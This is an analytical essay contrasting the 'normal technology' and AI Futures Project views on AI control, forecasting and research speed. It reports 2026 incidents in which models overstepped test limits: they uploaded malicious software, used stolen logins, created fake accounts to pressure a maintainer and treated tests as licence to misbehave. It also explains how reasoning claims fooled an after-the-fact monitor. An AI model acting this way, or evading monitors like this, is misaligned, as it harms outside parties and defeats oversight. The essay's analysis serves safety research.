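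The joke rests on a claim that ordinary cybersecurity relies on three simplifying assumptions: defenders know for certain that some things are on their side, attackers spend less on any one target than a state could, and no hacker will permanently escape or overturn the legal system. A hostile superintelligence would violate all three. The Project illustrates the first assumption with Gmail's spam filter, which is close to the defence that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend against phishing. If filters and monitors are themselves advanced AI, defenders can't be certain that these tools are on their side.

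The Project adds that a form of alignment is central in espionage, unlike in ordinary cybersecurity. The CIA presumably has excellent computer security, but it still has to worry about whether its employees are Russian spies. The comparison is good, but it also supports control. Intelligence agencies vet their staff, and they also restrict what each employee can see because they know vetting sometimes fails.

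An adversary like Mossad is dangerous because it is both hostile and extremely capable. The Project would remove the hostility by making sure that Mossad never wants to kill us. But it objects to relying on control because of capability, since it doubts that AI will stay weak enough for control to keep working. In *AI 2027*, a mediocre control system does help humanity survive long enough to find something better. Narayanan and Kapoor would deny that AI will become that capable an adversary relative to people who have their own AI. The two sides could still disagree about this even if both were certain the AI was hostile.

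### The test incidents of 2026

In 2026, models got into real outside systems during security tests, which gave both camps some evidence to argue about. In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, on four cases involving its Claude models. An outside partner had built exercises in which the models had to find a secret on a fictional target's computer. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to the public repository that supplies most Python programs. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a real security company's database.

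Anthropic had said in July that these were closer to operational failures, since the models kept writing that their targets were simulated. It changed its mind after rerunning Mythos 5 from various points in the episode with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but didn't meaningfully change what it did. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says the models read the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that they were reckless in pursuing their tasks.

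The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July. According to its technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 of 122 attempts at two security challenges. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of these, in 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no harm to anyone.

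UK AISI deliberately gave the models internet access. Its *Incident Report* explains that it tests models under permissive conditions, with some safety filters off, to find out what they can do. But it also made mistakes. Cyber Daily reports that the tasks had no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive solutions, and that AISI hadn't realised it needed to forbid the models from manipulating people. AISI said the need for such instructions hadn't been clear "when using models with alignment training", so the testers had, in effect, relied on alignment where they could have used control.

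These incidents can easily be read as security failures. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames faulty test environments, says that cybersecurity standards already several years old could have prevented the faults, and denies that the models outsmarted the people testing them. Anthropic agrees that its four incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

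But they also wouldn't have happened if the models had stopped when they found themselves on the real internet. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) accepts both that a test environment has to prevent harm however a model behaves and that the model's failure to respect its limits contributed. The accompanying technical report by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often attacked in simulated versions of the test, even where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The report found similar problems in other companies' models.

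Either good isolation or good behaviour would have prevented the incidents, so they can't show which matters more. They are better evidence of what kind of AI the two camps are dealing with. In its four cases, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. These were goal-directed systems that pursued an assigned goal much too hard. The incidents show that control has to cope with AI that actively looks for ways around obstacles, but they aren't examples of deceptive alignment.

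When Anthropic recreated the security exercise in simulation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs. In all of the harmful runs, it appeared to treat at least part of the situation as fake, and it seems to have treated the idea that it was in a test as permission to behave badly. In this respect, it was almost the opposite of a model that pretends to be safe, which would behave well in a test and badly in reality.

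The newer models' results are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful in 31% and 33% of runs of the same exercise. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise that they are being evaluated. If they are recognising evaluations, their better scores would be weak evidence of how they behave outside tests. The improvement is also not universal. UK AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

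### How the incidents changed the argument for control

Kapoor and Narayanan responded with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), their longest piece on AI safety since the 2025 essay. It concentrates on a case at OpenAI in which hundreds of agents got onto the internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. They think known control methods would have prevented it, but they don't treat the wider problem as solved. They say control will keep up with more capable agents only if companies invest enough in it. They still expect extra spending on control to achieve more than extra spending on alignment.

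They also admit that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are developing and testing AI, before widespread deployment. This is a significant gap in the argument that AI earns access gradually, because the tests meant to show whether a model is safe gave it an opportunity to do harm. They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular areas such as hacking.

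The original essay, "AI as Normal Technology", expected market forces to be the main thing keeping people in control, because poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be good business. Anthropic's account of training Mythos 5 challenges this view. The company made two versions, one trained with exercises that rewarded accepting legitimate limits and one trained without them. Employees found the version without the exercises much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving them out a mistake. In a later experiment, a version of the model with more of this training showed less of the biased reasoning, so alignment training seems to have been a practical option here as well as control.

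The evidence on monitoring is mixed. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can halt a run, reliably caught behaviour like that seen in the incidents. A different monitor, which reviews records afterwards, would have missed the worst case. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning, because it had accepted the model's claims about a simulation. This didn't require Mythos 5 to plan to deceive the monitor, but for a model that did, putting such claims in its reasoning would be an obvious method to try.

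Kapoor and Narayanan are somewhat reassured that agents' bad behaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were "incompetent at hiding their traces". Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, is less reassured, arguing that companies have tightened containment since the summer but that their ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept up with what AI can do. One of Anthropic's four incidents supports this concern. It happened in January 2026, but the company's first search of about 141,000 records missed it, and the company discovered it only in August, even though, as far as Anthropic can tell, the model hadn't tried to hide anything.

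## Whether AI can far exceed people who use AI

How long the limits on an AI hold depends partly on how far its abilities exceed those of the people who set them. Narayanan and Kapoor think the gap will stay fairly small in most areas that matter, because they compare AI with people who use AI themselves.

### Power instead of intelligence

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a technology's effects depend on power, and that intelligence is the wrong thing to measure. Intelligence has no clear definition that works across species, let alone a single scale. People today differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor describe modern humans as already "superintelligent" in that sense, compared with people who had no technology. They count AI among the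 tools, so an advance in AI can increase what people can do as well as what AI can do alone.

"AI as Normal Technology" expects AI capabilities to keep rising and accepts that machines already far exceed people at chess, where someone playing alongside a program can hardly do better than copy its moves. It attributes this gap to speed, which it argues matters in few real-world tasks. Where speed does matter, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and people stay in charge of the whole system.

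"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI will "blow past human performance" in at most a relatively small number of real-world cognitive tasks. This claim is about the gap between AI and people who use AI, so AI could keep improving for a century without refuting it, provided that people using AI improved by about as much.

### The part of an outcome that nobody can predict

Their main reason for expecting a small gap is irreducible error, the part of an outcome that no forecaster can predict. One common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, shows how it works. For a yes-or-no question, the score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so lower is better. If an event has a true chance p and a forecaster says q, the forecaster's average score will be

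(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

A forecaster's average error combines the forecaster's own mistake with irreducible error. Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning an election. A forecaster who says 60% will have an average squared error of 0.22, while a perfect forecaster will have one of 0.21. Even the best AI can therefore beat the first forecaster by only 0.01 on average. Chess has no such irreducible error because the game involves no chance.

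Narayanan and Kapoor think people already perform close to the limit of what is possible at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, and at persuading people to act against their own interest. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at either, "particularly teams of humans and especially if augmented with simple automated tools".

The floor depends on what forecasters know, so a forecaster who finds more information can get below a floor that looks fixed to everyone else. Suppose a new poll could show that the candidate's chance was 90% in half of such races and 50% in the other half. The irreducible error would then average 0.17. The poll would lower a perfect forecaster's score by 0.04, four times what the first forecaster could gain by using the old information perfectly.

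### Why would the limit be near human level?

The AI Futures Project answers the argument about intelligence with *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, a 2017 parody paper by Garfinkel and colleagues. The paper uses the usual objections to superintelligence to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Size, like intelligence, has no clear definition, since a snake could be 40 feet long and six inches wide. A person standing on top of a train is also, in some sense, larger than the train. The Project advises ignoring these objections and saying confidently that a jumbo jet is larger than a human.

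The parody works well against the idea that nobody can meaningfully call one thing more intelligent than another. It works less well against the argument about power, because a jumbo jet is far larger than its pilot and still goes where the pilot steers it.

On the two predictions, the Project agrees that some error is irreducible but sees no reason to put the limit at the human level. It doubts that there is a human level, because the best person in a city of a million will usually beat the best person in a village of 100, and better methods and equipment keep raising the record. It says people would have put the limit of forecasting at professional pundits in 1980, at individual superforecasters (the unusually accurate forecasters whom the political scientist Philip Tetlock identified) by 2010, and at teams of superforecasters by 2020. The Project makes the same argument about persuasion,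 saying that someone who had only ever seen their own village could hardly have predicted someone as persuasive as Ronald Reagan.

People have repeatedly put the limit too low, but this history doesn't show that there is a lot of room left. A commenter on the Project's post, who agrees with its overall view, pointed out that athletes also keep breaking records, but by smaller and smaller margins. The Project grants that forecasting was a well-chosen example and concedes in a footnote that the limit for forecasting could be "exactly where we are now". It expects most other skills to have more room for improvement.

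In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that rising human performance can't refute their thesis because it is central to it. They never meant that irreducible error was fixed forever. Better polling and training improve forecasts, and some of that training may come from research done with AI. They argue that forecasting, unlike chess, doesn't reward huge amounts of calculation, so a trained team with fairly simple software can get close to the highest accuracy possible.

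The reply makes their position more coherent but also harder to test. A team that can use any AI can copy the AI's answer, so it never has to fall behind. This happens in chess, where the human half of the team contributes almost nothing. Such a team would match the AI's score while the AI made all the decisions, which would do little to reassure anyone worried about control. The prediction in the original essay is more useful because it mentions only "simple automated tools", so the people would still have to do some of the work.

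### Forecasting results in 2026

When Narayanan and Kapoor published their prediction in April 2025, AI was well behind the best human forecasters. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments that compare a team of ten professional forecasters, called Pros, with a team of the ten best AI bots. In the table, a score of zero would mean the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

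| Round | Bot team's average score per question | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer figures come from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, which gives about a 94% chance of a gap at least that large between equally good teams. Individual Pros still took the top four places on a combined leaderboard and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

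Bots have done even better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines. An AI won it for the first time in September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). In October, AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reported that AI systems had taken the top two places. A year earlier, one of Metaculus's own bots had come 37th out of 551, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. But luck plays a large part in who wins a single contest with many entrants. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) calls such tournaments more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head tests, despite working with a company whose bot came third in the spring Cup.

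A third comparison points the same way. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. But the Institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is sound, and the Institute lists the same problem among its caveats.

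### What "meaningfully" would mean

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their predictions need to be more precise. They aren't sure how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration in forecasters (giving probabilities that are systematically too high or too low) or limited patience in persuaders.

The Metaculus scores suggest a reasonable standard for judging whether bots are meaningfully better. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means roughly that the bots gave the actual outcome a 57% chance when the Pros gave it 70%. If bots led by that much in several rounds, on geopolitical questions and against a team with ordinary software, it would be hard to deny that they were meaningfully better. A two-point lead would be like the difference between 71% and 70%, which would rarely change a decision.

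By this standard, the prediction has held so far. For the spring round, Metaculus gives a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37, which is hard to reconcile with a large lead for the bots. It also warns that an inconclusive result does not show that the teams are equal. There is less evidence on geopolitics, because the teams had only 99 questions in common that spring, on subjects ranging from elections to sport and cryptocurrency.

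The next few rounds should be more informative. The bots' score should stay around zero if people and machines are both near the lowest possible forecasting error, and keep rising if the AI Futures Project is right. The change from spring to summer was too small to favor either view. A flat score would also be ambiguous if the Pros were using AI, and de Neufville says that top human forecasters already use it for research.

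Some evidence does suggest a floor on forecasting error. On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters see the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. *The copier line* reports that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than they would have by copying that price, and that none demonstrably beat it. But a market price combines many people's judgements, so it is harder to beat than a trained team.

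Other evidence counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation, even though their prediction has held. They say forecasting gives AI no decisive advantage in speed. De Neufville considers speed AI's main advantage, because an AI can do in half an hour research that would take a person a week. For one question, a bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Finding information that others don't have time to look for is how a forecaster gets below the apparent floor. De Neufville also thinks the bots are not close to their best possible performance, since some of their weaknesses, such as trouble reading certain web pages, look easy to fix.

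AI may already be ahead at forecasting company earnings. Roberts (2026), in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, found that the startup's system beat analysts' estimates 40 times out of 50. However, companies tend to report earnings a little above those estimates, so a forecaster could often beat the analysts just by guessing higher. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional forecasting questions, but has not yet been shown to do so on conditional ones, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Conditional forecasts are the kind governments most need when choosing between policies.

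### Persuasion at a cost

The persuasion prediction is harder to check, because participants in most experiments have little at stake. Narayanan and Kapoor criticize one set of tests in which some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim. Others could be persuaded to give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do without persuasion. Neither result is much evidence about whether an AI could get an employee to hand over a password.

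*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people took an online quiz that paid them for accuracy, while either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. The model succeeded more often than the human persuaders, who were also paid for succeeding, and people it steered wrongly earned less. So the model was better than the human persuaders at getting people to act against their own interest. But the sums were small, and the human persuaders were not the trained teams that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. A stronger test would use experienced salespeople or negotiators, and targets who knew they had something serious to lose.

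Even if AI never became more persuasive than the best humans, it could persuade far more people. Suppose a con artist talks to 100 people a month and fools one of them. An AI with the same success rate that talked to a million people would fool 10,000. It would be no more persuasive in each conversation, but it would have gained a great deal of power. This is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor because they themselves distinguish capability from power.

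### If people can't keep up

Forecasting is a weak guide to whether people will keep up with AI well enough to keep it controllable, because chance limits how far AI can outperform people at it. Mathematics and computer hacking involve much less chance. De Neufville notes that language models can now solve important open problems in mathematics, and Kapoor and Narayanan have admitted underestimating how quickly AI could improve at hacking. Hacking would also be much more useful than predicting elections to an AI trying to escape its limits.

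Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's safety case would still hold if AI did far exceed people who use AI. A two-day delay on large bank transfers would work the same way however capable the AI was, as long as the software enforcing it had no flaws that a superhuman hacker could find. Controls that rely on human judgement would be weakened more, because an auditor might not understand what the AI had done and a supervisor might believe a false explanation from it.

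People could use AI to help with the checking, which is why the comparison is between AI and people who have it. But they would need AI that was aligned with their interests. The AI Futures Project argues that if the defender's and the attacker's systems are both misaligned, "then there is no defense". In the worse ending of *AI 2027*, American and Chinese AIs that are supposed to protect their countries from each other make a deal with each other instead. The Project allows that defence might be possible if only some systems were misaligned.

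The gap that matters for control is therefore between the most capable AI and people using the best AI they can trust. If the best AI they can trust is one of the simpler systems that Narayanan and Kapoor would use as overseers, people could be far behind, even if no AI could beat a team free to use every AI available. How far behind would depend on how many of the capable systems had goals that conflicted with their users' goals.

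## How fast AI improves and how fast it spreads

People are more likely to keep up with AI if they have time to learn to use it and to build defences against it. How much time they will have depends on how quickly researchers improve AI methods and how quickly AI spreads into everyday work and institutions. For example, within a month, a laboratory could double its models' capabilities while hospitals continued to treat patients as before.

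### Why electricity took forty years

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor divide a technology's progress into stages. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation is the development of products that use those methods. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises. Diffusion can be very slow because firms may have to reorganise and governments may have to change laws.

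"AI as Normal Technology" uses electricity as its main historical example. Factories could buy electric power for nearly 40 years before it made much difference to productivity statistics. Owners gained little from electrifying existing factories until they redesigned the whole building around production lines, which also meant giving workers more autonomy and hiring and training them differently. Each industry had to work out the details by trial and error.

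Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes can do serious harm. Epic, a health software company, made a sepsis prediction tool that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already found. Learning from practice can also be slow. AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but this took more than two decades because mistakes on a real road can kill someone.

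The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. It thinks self-driving cars took so long because AI needs much more data than a person does, and it sees no reason to assume this will always be true. That is a good answer for driving but a weaker one for medicine, where Narayanan points out that clinical trials often take 10 to 15 years. An AI that learned more from each patient might need fewer patients, but it would still have to wait to find out whether they got better.

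### How much people use AI

An August 2024 survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI. Personal computers had reached only 20% within three years of going on sale. But most people used AI infrequently, and the Knight Institute essay reports that it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, an average of 12 to 84 minutes per worker in a 40-hour week.

Narayanan and Kapoor later summed up the point as "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new capability overnight, but they may not use it. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day.

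The two camps cite very different figures for how much doctors use AI. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% said in 2024 that they used AI to help with a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The questions probably differed, and a doctor who occasionally checks a treatment plan with a chatbot could count as a user in one survey but not the other.

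These figures are now old, and spending on AI has grown very quickly since. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025, and at an annual rate of eight times in early 2026. By that spring, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $60 billion a year, according to the blog Second Thoughts. The blog describes this as extremely high for such a young technology but extremely low compared with what benchmark scores suggest the models could do.

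Software is a useful test of whether heavy use of AI quickly changes an industry, because programmers adopted it early. In September 2026, Narayanan wrote that AI was producing nearly all the code at many companies. Those companies were releasing software moderately faster, he wrote, but it was unclear whether users were better off. He argues that this is because coding and debugging were only about a third of a software engineer's work, and the rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If AI did the coding and debugging instantly and changed nothing else, an engineer could finish at most 1.5 times as much work as before.

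By the spring of 2026, AI had not visibly transformed the wider economy. In a May essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan cite Derek Thompson's evidence that GDP growth had been average and unemployment was below 5%. Employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. AI could still be contributing to growth without standing out in these figures. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that it raised labour productivity by between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points in 2024.

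### Automating AI research first

The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor pay too much attention to cautious users such as hospitals. It expects the most aggressive adopters to set the pace, and it cares most about AI companies, governments and armed forces.

Inside an AI company, most of the usual barriers to adoption are weak. The company doesn't have to sell the model to anyone, train unfamiliar users or wait for a regulator. Its staff know more about AI than almost anyone else, and they can start using a new model before the public has heard of it. The four stages still exist, but they all happen in one organisation with strong reasons to move quickly.

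In a debate with Narayanan on Bankless' *LIMITLESS* (2025), Kokotajlo described how AI could reach superintelligence. AI first automates coding, which speeds up research. The faster research produces AI that can automate the rest of the research process, and this AI produces superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, nearly all of this happens inside AI companies, so the economy looks much the same in 2027 as in 2025. New factories start to go up in 2028. Kokotajlo expects regulation and other bottlenecks to slow things down even then, but thinks an army of superintelligences could fully automate the economy in about a year instead of 20.

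The team estimated that AI slightly better than the best human researchers would make AI research about 25 times faster. Narayanan asked how being slightly better could make such a difference, and Kokotajlo mainly cited speed. An AI researcher that works 30 times as fast as a person is like a company that does 30 times as much work in a day but has a thirtieth of the computing power for each experiment. The team asked researchers how much a shortage of computing power would slow them down and subtracted that from the gain. It combined the result with other estimates and lowered the total to be cautious.

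In a 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say AI will probably take over more research gradually, without a single moment when recursive self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no sudden jump, but says a gradual process can still be extremely fast.

The more important disagreement is about what self-improvement would achieve. Narayanan says the term could describe an AI that tests thousands of small changes to its own design and keeps the ones that work, which he calls "glorified hyperparameter search" (automatic tuning of a model's settings). It could also describe an AI that replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas improve AI. He expects self-improvement to help most with things a computer can easily check, such as speed, and much less with creativity. Even if self-improvement succeeded completely in the laboratory, it wouldn't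 shorten clinical trials or change laws.

This is why recursive self-improvement is a crux for the AI Futures Project but, by their own account, not for Narayanan and Kapoor. The AI Futures Project expects it to produce AI capable enough to overcome such obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor have shifted a little on whether it will happen. In 2025 they wrote that the AI community was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, but by July 2026 Narayanan was telling machine-learning researchers that it was achievable in the lab.

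### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

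Doubling the overall pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' speed, as METR's Ajeya Cotra explains in a personal post, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Progress comes from both more computing power and better methods. Suppose each normally adds one unit of progress a month. To get from two units to four while computing power still adds one, better methods have to add three, so they must improve three times as fast. But finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If progress on methods is proportional to the square root of each, tripling it with the same computing power takes nine times as much work.

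Cotra's range is four to nine times. The figure today could be about ten, because faster research also uses up easy discoveries faster. Anthropic's staff informally estimate the speed-up from their internal models at about 12 times.

If the tenfold figure is even roughly right, AI research is not following the pattern Narayanan describes in software. A person whose work goes ten times faster can have spent at most a tenth of their original working time on tasks AI doesn't speed up. Narayanan estimates that software engineers spend about two thirds of their time on such tasks. Some of the gain could come from better ideas instead of time saved, but that wouldn't support his view either, since he expects good ideas to be among the hardest things to automate.

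METR's result calls for caution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check that evidence. Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where Narayanan would expect AI to improve fastest.

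Narayanan's team has been testing AI on more open-ended research. It gives agents a few thousand dollars and a machine-learning problem from an unpublished paper, so they can't look up the answer. People who have thought about the problem for months can then judge the agents' work. In September 2026, Narayanan wrote that the research showed limitations in the agents' creativity and judgement, but that AI might overcome these soon.

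In the same post, published before METR's assessment, he warned against equating task automation with faster progress, or faster progress with recursive self-improvement. He argued that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. METR's assessment is fairly strong evidence that automating tasks has sped up progress in at least one company. It doesn't show that people have become unnecessary there, or that anything outside the company will change quickly.

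### How the forecasts have done

The AI 2027 team has changed its mind several times. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that quantitative measures were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, but the score for AI's contribution to AI research was 17%. In comments on Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo and Lifland said the low score was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of that contribution at the start of the scenario, and that it had since grown about as quickly as they expected.

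FutureSearch, a group of outside forecasters, had thought from the start that research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention would make progress slower than the team predicted. It says the team moved towards its view during 2025, then moved away again in early 2026. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. They define this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

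METR's assessment changed them much more. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI is making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The scenario's threefold speed-up in January 2027 is for algorithms alone, so the two numbers aren't comparable. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. All of them now expect that at some point in 2027 an AI company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI.

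This is a big change to make mainly because of one report, especially when most of its evidence is secret. The team published quickly, warned that its modelling might contain errors, and got dates ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028 depending on the method. But the scenario that many people in 2025 dismissed as far too fast now looks about right on what its writers cared about most.

| | Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction | AI Futures Project's prediction |
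|---|---|---|
| AI's role in AI research | A gradual increase | A rapidly growing speed-up |
| The economy in 2026 and 2027 | Little change | Little change |
| After AI automates AI research | External limits still apply | Superintelligence within about a year |
| A transformed economy | Over decades | About a year after superintelligence |

Both sides therefore predicted the ordinary economic figures. METR's findings at Anthropic favor the AI Futures Project, but Narayanan and Kapoor can accept them without giving up their main argument, because they wrote in 2025 that the speed of progress in methods is "not directly relevant" to AI's effects. The two sides' predictions conflict only in the last two rows of the table. Lifland expects useful evidence about those predictions before AI matches top humans, but worries that none of it will be obvious enough to change people's minds.

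### Would a different speed change the policies?

The AI Futures Project would probably propose a different policy if it expected AI to improve more slowly. Lifland and colleagues call for an immediate industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement, because they expect automated AI researchers in 2027 and think companies are not on track to align them. They also worry that China could steal the technology. If they expected such systems in 2060, they could still have both worries, but they would have little reason to stop work this year. They also want the pause to keep misaligned AI from building its own successors, so speed alone doesn't explain the proposal.

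The effect of faster AI on Narayanan and Kapoor's position depends on what speeds up. If AI spread through offices much faster than they expect, they would be wrong about jobs. But their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute treats misuse separately, because a criminal doesn't have to reorganise a company before using a new tool. Their argument against nonproliferation even relies on AI spreading quickly. They say publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so restricting access can't gain much time. Faster diffusion of this kind would give them another reason to keep their policy.

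Faster AI improvement would be a bigger problem for the "normal technology" view than its proponents' statements suggest. They expect companies to test an AI on unimportant work before trusting it with more important work. Suppose a company wants six months of good results before it gives a model access to its payments, but a much better model comes out every two months. The company could use an old model, but competition would push it to shorten the trial or assume that the new model will behave like the last one.

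Slow diffusion is reassuring about jobs, but it also delays resilience, which is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's safety policy. They want schools, hospitals and power grids to strengthen their defences, and they admit that the American government is bad at organising this work. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt a useful diagnostic tool may take just as long to adopt a better security system, while attackers can use a new model on the day it comes out.

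They could still ask governments to pay for defences sooner, make companies test models for longer, or regulate fully automated AI research, as Narayanan already suggests, without accepting a halt. Accepting the AI Futures Project's view of speed would make all these measures more urgent, but it wouldn't by itself convince them that governments could enforce a ban or that people would lose control without one.

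## What the two sides agreed in their 2025 joint statement

Members of both teams have tried to work out where they disagree. In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on using AI to automate AI research. Sayash Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project and Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, attended. Over about two days, they looked for strong disagreements between the two camps about the near term. To their surprise, they found none, although they disagreed "wildly" about the long run.

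Carlini then drafted a joint statement from conversations with members of both teams at the workshop and elsewhere. Kapoor, Narayanan, Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views, and Asterisk published it on November 12, 2025. While the statement was still in progress, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that common ground on policy mattered more to them than shared beliefs. They thought even the easy policies would be hard to carry out, and that if the two camps couldn't achieve those, there was little hope for more radical ones.

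Only five people signed the statement, and the three from the superintelligence side all came from one organisation. Nobody from MIRI signed, so the statement is a poor guide to the views of people who want an outright halt. Carlini was also looking for common ground, and a text that five people have to approve will tend to leave out points they can't agree on.

### Why the next few years don't separate the camps

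CSET's account of the workshop helps to explain why the search for disagreements failed. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that participants with strong views fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress towards very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. They often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how the automation of research would go:

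- **Explosion:** AI takes over a growing share of the work, and each improvement speeds up the next, until research goes hundreds of times faster.
- **Fizzle:** AI takes over a growing share of the work, but the improvements are too small to keep the process going.
- **Bottleneck:** AI speeds up some tasks, but the tasks it can't do hold back the whole process.
- **Expanding pie:** Whenever AI takes over a task, researchers find that further progress needs something new that only people can provide.

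All four pictures look much the same at the start, when AI makes research perhaps 20% faster. Later evidence may not settle the disagreement, because each group can explain away results it didn't expect. If an AI struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, people who expect slow progress see a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expect fast progress blame poor software tools and think the AI will soon catch up. If AI automates more research tasks, those who expect fast progress think this will speed up the automation of the rest. Those who expect slow progress reply that these tasks were unusually easy to define and assess, so AI is just reaching the next obstacle sooner.

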